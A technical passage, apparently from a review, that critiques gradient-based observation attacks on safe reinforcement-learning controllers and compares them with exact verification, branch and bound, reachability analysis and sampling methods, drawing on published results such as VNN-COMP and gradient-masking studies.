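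The remainder R can matter even when ε is small, because a test of local optimality compares δ* with its close neighbours, and the first-order differences between them are tiny too. For a neighbour on the edge of the ℓ2 budget, at distance t from δ*, the first-order loss is only ‖g‖t²/(2ε). R can grow in proportion to t, so for small enough t it can outweigh that loss.

### Two functions that break it

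The claim fails for a single reading with F(δ) = δ − δ² and ε = 1. The slope at the true reading, δ = 0, is 1, so the lemma gives δ* = 1. This point is not a local optimum, because any small step back towards the true reading raises F, which reaches 0.25 at δ = 0.5. F is 0 at both δ* and the true reading, so the attack gains nothing. With ε = 0.4 the claim holds, because F rises all the way to the limit.

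With two readings, the lemma can fail however small the budget is. Let F(x, y) = x + xy under an ℓ2 budget ε. At the true observation, (0, 0), the gradient is (1, 0), so δ* = (ε, 0). At δ* the gradient is (1, ε), which does not point straight outward, so moving along the edge of the budget towards positive y raises F. This happens for every ε above zero, though the loss is small. At ε = 0.1, the lemma's perturbation gives F = 0.1 and the best one gives about 0.1005.

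The failure is typical of objectives with several readings. If F is quadratic, with second-derivative matrix H, then δ* is stationary only if g is an eigenvector of H, meaning that Hg is a multiple of g. This is always true with one reading but would be a coincidence with hundreds.

### What smoothness does guarantee

If F has smoothness constant β, the remainder lies between −βε²/2 and βε²/2 everywhere in the ℓ2 budget. No allowed perturbation can then raise F above F(0) + ε‖g‖ + βε²/2, and δ* raises it to at least F(0) + ε‖g‖ − βε²/2. Subtracting gives

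max F − F(δ*) ≤ βε².

So a single gradient step has a search gap of at most βε². For δ − δ² with ε = 1, the bound is 2 and the actual gap is 0.25. For x + xy with ε = 0.1, the bound is 0.01 and the gap is 0.0005. The bound is loose in both cases, but no smaller multiple of βε² is a valid bound for every function. For example, if F = kx − βx²/2 + βy²/2, the lemma's attack goes to (ε, 0) for any positive k, and its gap approaches βε² as k shrinks to zero.

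The bound is informative when βε is much smaller than ‖g‖, because the possible loss is then a small fraction of the predicted rise ε‖g‖. If 2βε < ‖g‖, the small-budget condition also applies, and the budget contains only one stationary point, which is the global optimum. Dymarsky also notes that the boundary of the image of one of Polyak's small balls comes only from the boundary of the ball. For a single objective, this means that the best perturbation uses the whole budget. The lemma therefore gives the correct length for the best perturbation in this case, but usually a slightly wrong direction.

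Repeating the step corrects the direction. For x + xy at ε = 0.1, recomputing the gradient at δ* and applying the formula again reduces the loss from about 0.0005 to about 0.0000001. A correct lemma about small budgets would therefore describe the repeated attack, but the lemma would still need a finite β, which a ReLU policy does not have.

### The attack in the lemma and the attack in the algorithm

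Even a corrected lemma would not cover the attack that Fan and colleagues run, which takes repeated sign steps and clips each reading to within ε of its true value. Under that ℓ∞ budget, δ* is generally not optimal even when F is exactly linear, because it leaves most readings well inside their limits. If F is equally steep in all 376 readings of the humanoid task, δ* moves each reading by about 5% of ε and gains about a nineteenth of what a full sign step would. The same argument does give a bound for a single full sign step, but not for a sequence of smaller ones. For d readings that bound is βdε², because a full sign step moves √d times as far as δ* in Euclidean distance.

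The lemma also uses the victim's policy, but the algorithm computes gradients through a surrogate. The victim's objective may still have a large gradient at a perturbation where the surrogate's objective stops rising.

A learned dynamics model adds another source of error, because its gradients can be wrong even when its predictions are accurate. For example, a prediction error of 0.02 sin(100x) never exceeds 0.02, but it changes the slope by up to 2. For Safe-Ant-Velocity, a task with a simulated walking robot, Fan and colleagues trained a dynamics model on 100,000 steps and measured a mean squared error of 0.000672 on 50 unseen trajectories. They conclude that the model supports reliable gradient-based attacks, but low prediction error alone doesn't establish this.

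A more important problem is that the lemma's objective, ψ(s + δ, π(s + δ)), applies δ to the robot's physical state as well as to its sensor reading. Zhang and colleagues corrected the same mistake in a reward-critic attack.

This mistake can reverse an attack's effect. Suppose a robot is a distance s to the right of a centre line, and its policy π(o) = −o/2 steers it halfway back. Let the constraint be its position after the move, ψ(s, a) = s + a. The lemma's objective is then (s + δ)/2, which rises with δ, so the attacker reaches the global maximum by choosing δ = ε, which reports the robot as farther right than it is. The policy responds by steering back harder. The robot's real position after the move is s − (s + δ)/2 = (s − δ)/2, so if s is larger than ε, the attacker has chosen the least harmful perturbation in the budget.

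The February version is inconsistent on this point, since one of its equations states the attack problem with the true state.

### A learned constraint with a bounded error

Theorem 1 of the February version turns to the objective gap. It assumes that the learned constraint ψ is never further than ξ from the true one. The consequence for an attack takes one line to derive. Write F_ψ for the attack objective under the learned constraint and F_c for the same objective under the true constraint. Let δ_ψ and δ_c be their global maximisers. Then

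F_c(δ_ψ) ≥ F_ψ(δ_ψ) − ξ ≥ F_ψ(δ_c) − ξ ≥ F_c(δ_c) − 2ξ.

An attacker who finds the global maximum of the learned objective therefore comes within 2ξ of the maximum of the true objective. If the search falls short of the learned maximum by G, the attacker comes within G + 2ξ of the true maximum. For one ℓ2 step on a smooth objective, this bound is βε² + 2ξ.

The middle inequality holds only if δ_ψ outperforms δ_c. Local optimality does not guarantee this, because δ_c may be far from δ_ψ within the budget. Even with a perfect constraint (ξ = 0), the attack on the two-peak function stops at the lower peak.

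A small error can create the local optimum that stops the search. Let the true objective be F_c(δ) = δ with a budget of 1, and let the learned one be δ + 0.01 sin(200δ), so that ξ = 0.01. The sine term is small but steep enough to create local maxima. An attack that starts at the true reading and takes short enough steps stops at the first local maximum, δ ≈ 0.01, where the true objective is about 0.01, while the best perturbation gives 1. The global maximiser of the learned objective would have lost at most 0.02.

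The assumption is demanding. If the true constraint is a cost that jumps from 0 to 1 at a threshold, a continuous ψ has nearly the same value just either side of the threshold, so ξ must be at least 0.5. Then 2ξ is at least 1, the whole range of the cost, and the guarantee holds trivially. It can only be useful if the true constraint is a graded quantity, such as a distance or a speed.

Fan and colleagues cite *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* (Kim, Swamy and colleagues, 2023) for learning the constraint. Its method alternates between training a policy for high reward under the current constraint and choosing a new constraint that penalises the trained policies as heavily as possible relative to the expert. By Theorem 3.1, the resulting policy's true cost over an episode of T steps exceeds the expert's by at most T times an average training error, which shrinks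 as the alternation continues. The theorem does not bound the distance between the learned constraint and the true one at any particular state.

Kim and colleagues argue against expecting such a bound. Demonstrations can't be used to distinguish two constraints that differ only at states the expert never visits. They give a condition under which the true constraint is identifiable, up to its scale, but it requires as many distinct expert policies as there are state-action pairs. A small grid world with 100 positions and 5 moves would need 500 expert policies, each of which could earn more reward without the constraint. An attack makes the problem worse because it is designed to drive the policy into the states that a safe expert avoids.

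In the later version of the attack paper, Fan and colleagues learn a score that can differ greatly from a cost. They train it towards −1 on states from the expert and towards +1 on states from a second policy, the learner. With equal numbers of each, the best-fitting score at a state is (p_L − p_E)/(p_L + p_E), where p_L and p_E are how often the learner and the expert visit it. A harmless state that only the learner visits therefore scores +1, the same as a violation. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that separating the two policies' states is a different target from identifying violations.

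### Upper bounds on the harm

Lemmas 2 and 3 of the February version bound the harm from above using Lipschitz constants, which limit how fast a function's value can change as its input changes. Lemma 2 covers one step under the expert policy π_E:

ψ(s + δ, π_E(s + δ)) ≤ ψ(s, π_E(s)) + L_ψε.

The proof first bounds the effect of moving the state while the action stays fixed, which is at most L_ψε. Fan and colleagues then argue that the effect of the changed action is approximately zero in a sufficiently small neighbourhood because the policy is continuous.

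This discards the effect of the changed action, which is the only way an observation attack does harm. Continuity makes that effect small when ε is small, but the remaining term, L_ψε, shrinks at the same rate. If ψ(s, a) = a and π_E(s) = 10s, moving the state with the action fixed has no effect on ψ, so L_ψ = 0. The lemma then allows no increase, although the actual increase can be 10ε.

The lemma's bound can also be too loose. If the policy ignores its observation, an observation attack has no effect, but the bound is still L_ψε. The one-step bound of Liu and colleagues is zero in this case because it includes the policy's Lipschitz constant, which is zero for such a policy.

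The same four researchers keep that constant in *Vulnerability Exploration of Safe Reinforcement Learning in Cyber-Physical Systems via STL Mining* (Fan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), where they attack policies through constraints written in signal temporal logic, with thresholds inferred from recorded behaviour. Their one-step bound multiplies three constants, so it is zero if any of them is zero. The constants measure how fast the action changes with the observation, how fast the next state changes with the action, and how fast the safety margin changes with the state.

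Lemma 3 extends the argument to an episode of T steps. It claims that an attack raises the total of ψ by at most

L_ψε(1 + L_f + L_f² + … + L_f^(T−1)),

where L_f limits how much a deviation grows from one step to the next. Its proof assumes from the outset that L_ψ covers the combined effect of state and action, which avoids the problem in Lemma 2. But it follows a single deviation of size ε through the episode, while the attacker adds a new one at every step.

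For example, a drone that moves at each step to the position its sensor reports will hover in place if the sensor is accurate. Let ψ be its distance from the starting point, so that L_ψ and L_f both equal 1. An attacker who adds 1 cm to every reading pushes the drone 1 cm further at each step. Over 100 steps, the lemma bounds the sum of these distances by 100 cm, but they run from 0 to 99 cm and add up to 4,950 cm. A correct bound has to add a new ε at each step and carry all the earlier ones forward.

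Fan and colleagues compare their bounds of 179, 232, 218 and 238 with the corresponding costs they observed, which were 42, 62, 141 and 120. Each observed cost is between 23% and 65% of its bound.

If the bounds are valid, each worst case lies between the observed cost and the bound. In the first pair, it could be 42, which would make the attack optimal, or 179, which would mean the attack caused less than a quarter of the possible harm. The comparison can't distinguish these cases. A weaker attack would satisfy the bound more easily, and even an attack that left the observations unchanged would satisfy it. An upper bound can show that an attack is near its optimum only if the two numbers are close, and even the closest pair, 141 and 218, differs by 77.

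The comparison is better read as a check on the bounds, since an observed cost above 179 would have shown that the derivation or the constants were wrong. In the paper on signal temporal logic, a similar check failed. Fan and colleagues estimated the constants for a simulated navigation task and obtained an upper bound of 0.3941 on the change in the safety margin, but only 89.1% of 1,000 perturbed samples stayed within it. A valid upper bound would have covered all of them, so either a constant was too low or one of the assumptions didn't hold. They attribute the excess to numerical approximation in estimating the constants and the margins, and count the result as strong support for the theory. The mean change was 0.2085, which is evidence that the formula gives the right order of magnitude, but a bound that about 11% of samples exceed can't certify a policy as safe.

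### What the later version keeps

The later version omits Theorem 1 and all three lemmas without giving a reason, and it does not claim that the attack reaches a local optimum. It also settles the question of the shifted state by specifying that the dynamics model receives the true observation, so the perturbation affects the objective only through the surrogate's action.

The search still takes sign steps, now 25 of size 0.05ε, which is enough to use the whole budget. It returns the last perturbation, which may not be the best one it reached, because fixed-length steps can oscillate around a peak. Keeping the best one would require one extra evaluation of the attacker's own models.

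## Exact and global search as a check on gradient attacks

A gradient attack returns the highest value of F it found, and that value alone says nothing about the search gap. To measure the gap, a tester needs the true maximum of F within the budget, or at least a proven upper bound on it. The three numbers always come in the same order:

attack value ≤ true maximum ≤ certified bound.

The search gap is at most the certified bound minus the attack value. If an attack reaches F = 0.8 and a proof shows that no allowed perturbation raises F above 0.85, the gap is at most 0.05. If the proof only shows that F stays below 3, the gap could be almost 2.2, so the bound tells the tester very little. The Lipschitz bounds of Fan and colleagues were too loose in this way.

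Testers usually use a complete verifier to check whether any allowed perturbation pushes F above a danger threshold. Given enough time, the verifier returns either a perturbation that does (a counterexample) or a proof that none exists. Otherwise, it times out. If it finds a counterexample where a gradient attack on the same F found nothing, the attack had a search gap, because the objective and horizon gaps are the same for both searches. The cause could be a local optimum, but it could also be a saddle, too few steps or useless gradients.

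### How a complete verifier searches a ReLU policy

If the policy and the cost critic are both ReLU networks, F is piecewise linear in δ. Each piece corresponds to one pattern of which neurons are on (have a positive input) and which are off. Under an ℓ∞ budget, a linear program finds the exact best perturbation within a piece. But N neurons have up to 2ᴺ on-off patterns. Branch and bound can find the maximum without visiting most of them.

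Take a network with one sensor reading, a budget of 1 and two neurons:

F(δ) = ReLU(z₁) + 2 ReLU(z₂), where z₁ = δ + 0.1 and z₂ = −δ − 0.3.

At the true reading, δ = 0, only the first neuron is on and the slope is 1. A gradient attack therefore climbs to δ = 1, where F = 1.1. If we set the danger threshold at 1.3, the attack finds no danger.

1. Bound each neuron. Over the whole budget, z₁ lies between −0.9 and 1.1, and z₂ between −1.3 and 0.7. F is therefore at most 1.1 + 2 × 0.7 = 2.5. This bound is crude, because no single δ makes both neurons large.
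2. Split on a sign. If z₁ is positive, δ is above −0.1. The second neuron is then off and F is at most 1.1. If z₁ is negative, the first neuron outputs zero and F is at most 1.4.
3. Discard hopeless branches. The branch with z₁ positive cannot beat the 1.1 that the attack already reached, so the verifier drops it.
4. Repeat on what is left. The verifier splits the other branch on the sign of z₂. With z₂ negative, F is 0, and the verifier drops that branch too. With z₂ positive, F = −2δ − 0.6, which peaks at 1.4 when δ = −1.

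No branches remain, so the true maximum is 1.4. The attack had a search gap of 0.3, and the policy is unsafe.

Tighter bounds reduce the number of splits needed. Current verifiers usually use convex relaxation, which encloses each undecided ReLU between straight lines. For a neuron whose input z ranges from l < 0 to u > 0, the upper line is u(z − l)/(u − l). In the example, the two upper lines add up to F ≤ 1.25 − 0.15δ, which is at most 1.4, so the bound is exact before any split. In deeper networks, the slack in each line accumulates through the later layers, and splitting becomes necessary again.

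The bounds can also help locate counterexamples. *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations* (2023) describes a verifier that runs the real network on the input at which the relaxed network attains its bound. In the example, that input, δ = −1, is the counterexample.

*Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2019) points out that branch and bound can handle any network for which suitable bounds are available, not only ReLU networks. This would include policies with smooth units such as tanh. Where the network is curved, the verifier narrows the interval around the maximum but may not reach its exact value.

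### Why the cost grows

Every undecided neuron can double the number of branches. Neurons that keep the same sign over the whole budget need no split, so the search takes more computation with a larger ε as well as with a larger network. A controller with 300 neurons has up to 2³⁰⁰ (about 10⁹⁰) activation patterns. Croce and Hein (2018), in *A randomized gradient-free attack on ReLU networks*, note that finding the smallest harmful perturbation is NP-hard and that exact methods based on mixed-integer optimisation do not scale to large networks.

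*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a set of test problems that illustrates this difficulty. Each problem uses a network with a single hidden layer to encode a random logical formula with up to 100 variables. A counterexample exists exactly when some assignment of true and false satisfies the formula, so a verifier that was fast on every such network would also quickly solve a standard NP-complete problem.

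A verifier can also split the ranges of the sensor readings instead of the neurons. Halving each range gives 32 boxes for five readings, which is manageable, but 2³⁷⁶ boxes for the humanoid's 376 readings. Tests usually use small controllers because they have few neurons and few sensor readings.

### What gradient attacks missed on image classifiers

The largest direct count of missed counterexamples comes from image classifiers. In *A Branch and Bound Framework for Stronger Adversarial Attacks of ReLU Networks*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022) tested eight classifiers of handwritten digits or small photographs on 10,000 images each, under ℓ∞ budgets. They ran two versions of PGD, each with 1,000 steps and 500 random restarts, and AutoAttack, a standard ensemble of attacks. Where all of these attacks failed, they used a verifier to try to prove the image safe. On the images that were still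 undecided, they ran their own method, BaB-Attack, which searches over the on-off patterns of the network's ReLU units.

| Classifier | First attacks broke | Verifier proved safe | Undecided | BaB-Attack then broke |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (digits) | 1,576 | 8,171 | 47 | 20 |
| B (digits) | 2,271 | 6,746 | 616 | 32 |
| C (photographs) | 1,664 | 4,748 | 151 | 3 |
| D (photographs) | 1,643 | 4,965 | 265 | 1 |
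| E (photographs) | 2,069 | 4,435 | 914 | 6 |
| F (photographs) | 4,207 | 900 | 1,207 | 26 |
| G (photographs) | 1,071 | 5,015 | 0 | – |
| H (photographs) | 463 | 2,243 | 1 | – |

On classifiers A to F, BaB-Attack broke 88 images that had survived 500 restarts. The first attacks missed about 0.7% of the breakable images if these 88 were the only misses, and 19% if the 3,112 images still undecided are all breakable too. The first attacks found every breakable image on classifier G and missed at most one on H. Both G and H were trained with a method designed to make proofs easy, so they may not be typical.

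BaB-Attack keeps a pool of near misses, many of them from PGD. Running PGD again from these points did not help, because PGD or a stronger attack had already optimised them. BaB-Attack instead fixes the on-off states of neurons on which most near misses agree, frees the other neurons, and passes the smaller problem to an exact solver. On classifier B, adding this step to the tree search raised the number of successes from 6 to 31. This would be expected if PGD had stopped at local optima whose on-off patterns were close to those of harmful perturbations. But Zhang, Wang and colleagues also name misleading gradients as a reason why attacks fail, and the experiment doesn't separate the two explanations. A random search that uses no gradients, with more steps than its default, broke 4 of the undecided images on A and 3 on B.

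PGD looks better on the competition's image problems. One entrant, SuperSimple, is a deliberately minimal baseline that runs PGD and then computes bounds without splitting. On three sets of image problems it found 33 of 33, 11 of 11 and 126 of 127 known counterexamples. There may be others, since the best verifier on each set left a combined total of 90 cases undecided. Some entrants also use PGD to look for counterexamples, so the known ones may be mostly those that PGD finds easily.

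The organisers also include networks whose designers hid counterexamples to make them hard for PGD to find. These show that someone can build a network to defeat PGD, but not how often ordinary training produces a network that PGD fails on.

### What gradient attacks missed on controllers

ACAS Xu is a set of 45 networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each has five inputs and 300 ReLU neurons. Ladner and colleagues report results on 186 cases, each pairing a network with a safety property and a time limit of about two minutes. Three verifiers decided every case, and the property held in 139 and failed in 47.

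SuperSimple found 38 of the 47 counterexamples, so its gradient attack missed 9, or 19%. Because every case has a known answer, undecided cases don't affect this figure. But the figure covers only one simple attack, and more careful tuning might lower it. Another entrant, n2v, which looks for counterexamples with PGD, also found 38.

SobolBox, which searches without access to the network's internals, did better, finding 42 of the 47. It spreads sample points evenly over the input region, then refines the most promising ones with a swarm search and a local optimiser. Its result suggests that wide coverage helped more than exact gradients on these problems, but sampling the region evenly takes little computation with five inputs and is impossible with hundreds.

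Unlike reinforcement learning policies, the ACAS Xu networks were trained to reproduce a precomputed table of scores. Their properties also cover whole regions of flight states, which can contain more separate local maxima than the small range of inputs a slight sensor error could produce.

Another set of problems, Cersyve, comes from control tasks with two to six state variables. Each network combines a controller, a model of the dynamics, a safety constraint and a safety certificate, which defines a region of states. The verifier must check that every state in the region satisfies the constraint and that the controller never takes the system out of the region in one step. If both hold, a system that starts in the region stays safe forever, so a one-step search can prove safety for the whole episode. Covering observation attacks as well would require adding the perturbation δ as an input.

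The certificates failed in six of the twelve Cersyve cases, and SuperSimple found a counterexample in all six. It proved none of the other six cases safe, but three complete verifiers proved all of them safe. Those proofs show that PGD missed no counterexamples in these cases, which PGD's results alone could not have established.

Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it. A proof of safety is harder to check, and verifiers have bugs. Across the main track, the organisers recorded 94 incorrect or unsupported results from the verifier NeuralSAT and 58 from the verifier nnenum. In the long term, Ladner and colleagues want to require verifiers to output their proofs of safety. SobolBox illustrates a different risk, because it declares some networks safe when its search finds no violation. Its developer calls these verdicts "high-confidence but unsound".

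### Certified actions in attacked policies

In a 2020 study, Zhang and colleagues trained policies for four Atari games and tested them against observation attacks that could change each pixel by up to 1/255 of its range. For each policy, they measured the score under PGD and the share of actions with a certificate, which is a proof that no allowed perturbation could change the action. They used convex relaxation for the proofs.

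Two of the Pong policies kept the maximum score of 21 under a ten-step PGD attack, but their certified shares were 0% and 100%. The first was trained against perturbations found by PGD, and the second against bounds from convex relaxation. The 0% result does not prove that harmful perturbations exist for the PGD-trained policy, because a relaxation without splitting can fail to certify a safe action.

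For the policy with a certified share of 100%, no perturbation can change any action in the 50 test episodes, so each attacked episode unfolds exactly like the unattacked one. A better search, a better objective or a plan that spans many steps would therefore not help the attacker. The certificate covers only these 50 episodes.

Most results fall in between. In RoadRunner, the policy trained with convex relaxation scored about 44,700 under a 50-step attack, nearly the same as without an attack, but only 47.5% of its actions were certified. For the other actions, the attack may have missed perturbations that a better search would find, or the bounds may be loose. Zhang and colleagues add that certifying the reward, rather than individual actions, is infeasible for most tasks because the dynamics and rewards are too complex. If an attack can change one action, every later state may change too.

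### Searching whole trajectories

Control engineers have long searched for failures over entire trajectories, a practice known as falsification. They simulate the controller and its surroundings together and look for inputs that make the system violate a requirement. The objective is often a safety margin like the one Jiang and colleagues use, taken over the whole run. Searching over the whole run addresses the horizon gap, but gradient steps through a long simulation can still end at a local optimum.

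*Gray-box Adversarial Testing for Control Systems with Machine Learning Component* (Yaghoubi and Fainekos, 2018) combines a randomised search with steps that follow gradients through the closed loop. The combination outperformed simulated annealing, a random search that accepts some worsening moves at first and fewer as it goes on. This is evidence that gradients help a global search, but it doesn't show how often the gradient steps alone would have got stuck, because the comparison was between the combination and annealing.

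Another approach is to sample failures instead of maximising harm. *RADIUM* (2024) gives each disturbance φ a weight

p(φ) ∝ p₀(φ) exp(−[J* − J(φ)]₊),

where p₀ is how likely the disturbance is beforehand, J is the cost it causes and J* is the cost that counts as a failure. The bracket [x]₊ equals x when x is positive and eˣ − 1 otherwise. A disturbance whose cost falls short of J* by 1 therefore gets 37% of the weight of an equally likely one at the threshold. Above the threshold the weight levels off at about 2.7 times, so the sampler has little reason to prefer a catastrophe to an ordinary failure.

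A Markov chain Monte Carlo sampler draws disturbances in proportion to these weights. It proposes random moves, which can be biased uphill along the gradient, and sometimes accepts a downhill move, which lets it leave a local optimum. On the two-peak function from earlier, with all perturbations equally likely beforehand, the weight at the bottom of the dip is 44% of the weight at the lower peak, so the sampler crosses easily. Multiplying all costs by 20, however, reduces the weight at the dip to less than a ten-millionth of the weight at the lower peak, and the sampler would then be stuck in practice, as PGD is.

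*A Bayesian approach to breaking things* (2023) tested sampling on problems such as planning paths for several robots and controlling a power grid. Sampling predicted failure modes better than existing adversarial optimisation. Where the simulator was differentiable, gradient-based samplers converged more than twice as fast as gradient-free ones. *RADIUM* likewise found more diverse failures than a search for the worst failure. Neither result shows that the optimisers were stuck in local optima, because even a perfect optimiser returns only the worst failure and so would score poorly on diversity.

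Reachability analysis does away with local search over trajectories. Let m(s) be a safety margin that is negative in unsafe states, and let f give the next state. Working backwards from the last step T, where V_T(s) = m(s), compute

V_t(s) = min{ m(s), min over allowed δ of V_{t+1}(f(s, π(s + δ))) }.

If V₀(s) is negative, some sequence of perturbations leads from s to a violation. The recursion includes every later attack, so there is no horizon gap. If the computation covers a grid of states and tries every δ on a second grid, it uses no gradients and cannot get stuck at a local optimum, but the spacing of both grids limits its accuracy.

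*Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (2022) applies a continuous-time form of this analysis, without the attacker, to camera-based controllers for a wheeled robot with five state variables and an aircraft with three. The analysis runs over the state variables instead of thousands of pixels because a simulator can render the image for each state. The paper shows that a search without gradients can find failures of an image-based controller, but it doesn't measure what a gradient attack would have missed.

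### Where exact search stops

The number of grid points grows exponentially with the number of state variables. With 100 values per variable, the aircraft needs a million grid points and the robot ten billion. The simulated walker that Zhang and colleagues attacked has 17 state variables and would need 10³⁴. *Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (2024) replaces the grid with DeepReach, a method that approximates the set of failing states from data, and leaves self-driving cars and robot arms to future work. This approximation can miss failures, so it is no longer a certified bound.

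Stronger assumptions about the system can raise the limit. *Synthesis-guided Adversarial Scenario Generation for Gray-box Feedback Control Systems with Sensing Imperfections* (2021) searches for failures when the controller is unknown but the tester has a model of the machine it controls. For machines that switch between linear rules of motion, one version of the method handles up to four state variables and another handles ten or more. Walking robots fall outside this class because their motion is nonlinear between the moments when they make or break contact with the ground.

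A verifier for a single step can also check a whole episode, but the problem grows with every step. Chaining 20 steps of a 300-neuron controller gives a network of 6,000 neurons, not counting any needed to model the dynamics. The alternative is to compute an enclosure of all the states the system could reach after each step and use it as the starting set for the next. Any excess width then compounds, so if each step makes the enclosure 10% wider than it should be, it is more than 100 times too wide after 50 steps.

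Whether a verifier finishes in time depends on how the network was trained as well as on its size. The competition's organisers report that the leading verifier settled about 95% of 60,000 cases, within 1,000 seconds each, on six image classifiers trained to be easy to certify. It ran out of time in 14% of cases on the hardest of the six. Most policies have had no such training. Nobody can currently compute the worst case for a humanoid with 376 inputs over an episode of hundreds of steps, so a tester has to judge a gradient attack by indirect signs.

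## Measurements of the gradient: flat, unstable and misleading directions

Besides the stationarity measure c, a tester can log several quantities while an attack runs. The length of the gradient shows how steep F is. The cosine similarity between successive gradients shows how much the gradient's direction changes from step to step. It is 1 if the two gradients point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. The difference between F after a small step and its linear prediction measures curvature. Measuring the spread of final values over random restarts takes more computation, because the tester has to run the attack many times on the same observation.

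None of these quantities measures the search gap. Gradient length means little on its own, because dividing F by 1,000 divides every gradient by 1,000 but does not change the sign steps, the normalised ℓ2 steps or the locations of the optima. An attack can also follow a steady gradient direction and still miss the global optimum. On the two-peak function, for example, every gradient on the way to the lower peak points to the right, so the cosine similarity is 1 throughout.

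### Classifiers trained with rewards

*Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization* (June 2026) reports that models trained by reinforcement learning have smaller gradients and less stable attack directions than networks of the same design trained by supervised learning. The models are image classifiers, not controllers. Each one receives an image, picks a label, earns a reward of 1 if the label is correct, and starts again with a new image. The main results are for a six-layer network on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes.

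On unattacked images, the average gradient length was 2.16 for the supervised network and 1.95 for the reward-trained one. The networks differed far more during a PGD attack of 250 steps of length 0.3, with an ℓ2 budget of 7.0 and pixel values between 0 and 1. The supervised network's gradients were about 0.6 long, and successive gradients had a cosine similarity of about 0.8. For the reward-trained network, these values were about 0.1 and −0.2. After the attack, the supervised network classified 5% of the images correctly and the reward-trained network 56%.

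The paper links these measurements to the attack's failure with a bound. It assumes that F has a finite smoothness constant β within the budget. One step of length α or less then raises F by at most α times the gradient length, plus βα²/2 for curvature. Adding up τ steps gives

F(δ_τ) − F(0) ≤ α(‖g₀‖ + ‖g₁‖ + … + ‖g_{τ−1}‖) + βα²τ/2.

A second bound concerns the margin, the amount by which the correct label's score exceeds the highest score of any wrong label. If the margin changes by at most L per unit of distance, an attack that ends a distance R from its starting point lowers the margin by at most LR. Steps in opposing directions cancel, which keeps R small.

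Both bounds apply only to what one run of the attack achieves, so they do not limit how high F rises elsewhere in the budget. They are also too loose to account for the result. With gradient lengths of 0.1, the first bound allows F to rise by 7.5 even without the curvature term. If F is the usual cross-entropy loss, the network must misclassify an image once F exceeds ln 10 (about 2.3), because the correct label then has a probability below one tenth. Steps cancelling each other out would not explain the failure either, since 250 steps of 0.3 in unrelated directions would typically end about 4.7 from the start, well over half the budget.

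The paper's tables show that the ℓ2 attack missed many adversarial examples. Each image has 3,072 pixel values, so an ℓ∞ perturbation of 16/255 has a Euclidean length of at most 3.48 and fits within an ℓ2 budget of 3.5 or 7.0. The table gives the share of images that each network still classified correctly under PGD.

| Budget | Greatest ℓ2 length | Supervised | Reward-trained |
|---|---|---|---|
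| ℓ∞, 8/255 | 1.74 | 13.35% | 15.76% |
| ℓ2, 2.0 | 2.0 | 17.59% | 69.05% |
| ℓ∞, 16/255 | 3.48 | 0.29% | 4.18% |
| ℓ2, 3.5 | 3.5 | 14.26% | 65.52% |
| ℓ2, 7.0 | 7.0 | 5.00% | 55.77% |

On the reward-trained network, the ℓ∞ attack at 16/255 left 4.18% of test images correctly classified. The ℓ2 attack left 55.77%, although it could have used all the same perturbations, so it missed a harmful perturbation for at least 51% of the images. On the supervised network, it missed one for at least 4%.

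Both attacks used gradients of the same network, so those gradients held enough information to fool it on nearly every image. The paper suggests that taking signs discards the features of the gradient that reward training disrupts. Another possible cause, which the paper does not test, is numerical. An ℓ2 step divides by the gradient's length, and software that guards against division by zero takes tiny steps where the gradient is almost zero. Sign steps keep their full length. This would fit the reward-trained network's accuracy falling only from 71% to 69% as the ℓ2 budget rose from 0.5 to 2.0, as if the attack had barely changed most images.

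The reward-trained network was still vulnerable to perturbations computed on the supervised network, which reduced its accuracy to 8%, compared with 49% for perturbations computed from its own gradients. Its advantage over the supervised network also nearly disappeared under AutoAttack, the standard ensemble of attacks, which left both networks with about 12% accuracy. The paper concludes that reward training made harmful perturbations harder to find but did not remove them.

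These results probably do not carry over to control policies. During training, the classifier picked half of its labels uniformly at random and the rest from its own probabilities. With ten classes, its average update is therefore the supervised update multiplied by the chance of picking the correct label, which lies between 0.05 and 0.55. A driving policy, by contrast, learns from delayed rewards, and its actions determine which states it sees next. The reward-trained classifiers also trained for 2,000 passes through the data, compared with 100 for the supervised ones, and the extra training could have changed the gradients. The effect was also inconsistent across classifiers. With a larger pretrained network, accuracy under PGD was 68% for the supervised version and 65% for the reward-trained version.

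### Gradient masking

A defence masks the gradient if it makes the gradient useless to an attacker but leaves the harmful perturbations in place. In *Measuring the False Sense of Security*, Gomes (2022) looked for ways to measure masking on CIFAR-10 classifiers. The preprint still contains drafting notes, so its numbers warrant some caution. The table gives accuracy under three attacks with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, and the average cosine similarity between the perturbations from consecutive PGD iterations.

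| Network | One-step attack | PGD | AutoAttack | Step agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 43.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.04 |
| Trained on PGD attacks | 35.0% | 29.5% | 27.5% | 0.59 |
| Trained on one-step attacks | 77.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.08 |
| Adversarial Interpolation | 76.0% | 73.5% | 39.0% | 0.30 |

The network trained on one-step attacks had 71% accuracy on clean images and scored higher under a one-step attack. Its loss rises sharply along the gradient near the image and then drops, so a single long step overshoots the peak. PGD, which takes shorter steps, made the network misclassify every image. Adversarial Interpolation, a published defence, withstood even PGD, and only the stronger ensemble revealed its weakness.

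Gomes recommends step agreement as a measure of masking because, across the networks he tested, low agreement was associated with a large difference between the one-step attack and stronger ones. But the undefended network had the lowest agreement in the table, and PGD broke it completely. The value of −0.2 in the June 2026 paper is therefore not, by itself, evidence of a failed attack. Gomes notes that the normal range depends on the type of network, so a tester first needs to measure a robust network of the same type.

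Masking can stop an attack where there is no local optimum. Suppose a policy's steering command is tanh(10 − 50δ), where 1 means full right, −1 means full left and δ is the position error in metres. An attacker who wants the car to turn left sets F(δ) = −tanh(10 − 50δ). F rises steadily from the true reading to the limit at δ = 0.3, so in exact arithmetic a sign attack would go straight to the limit. But the slope at the true reading is only about 0.0000004, and in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic tanh(10) rounds to exactly 1. The computed gradient is then typically zero, and the attack never moves. The stationarity test uses the same computed gradient, so it also gives c = 0.

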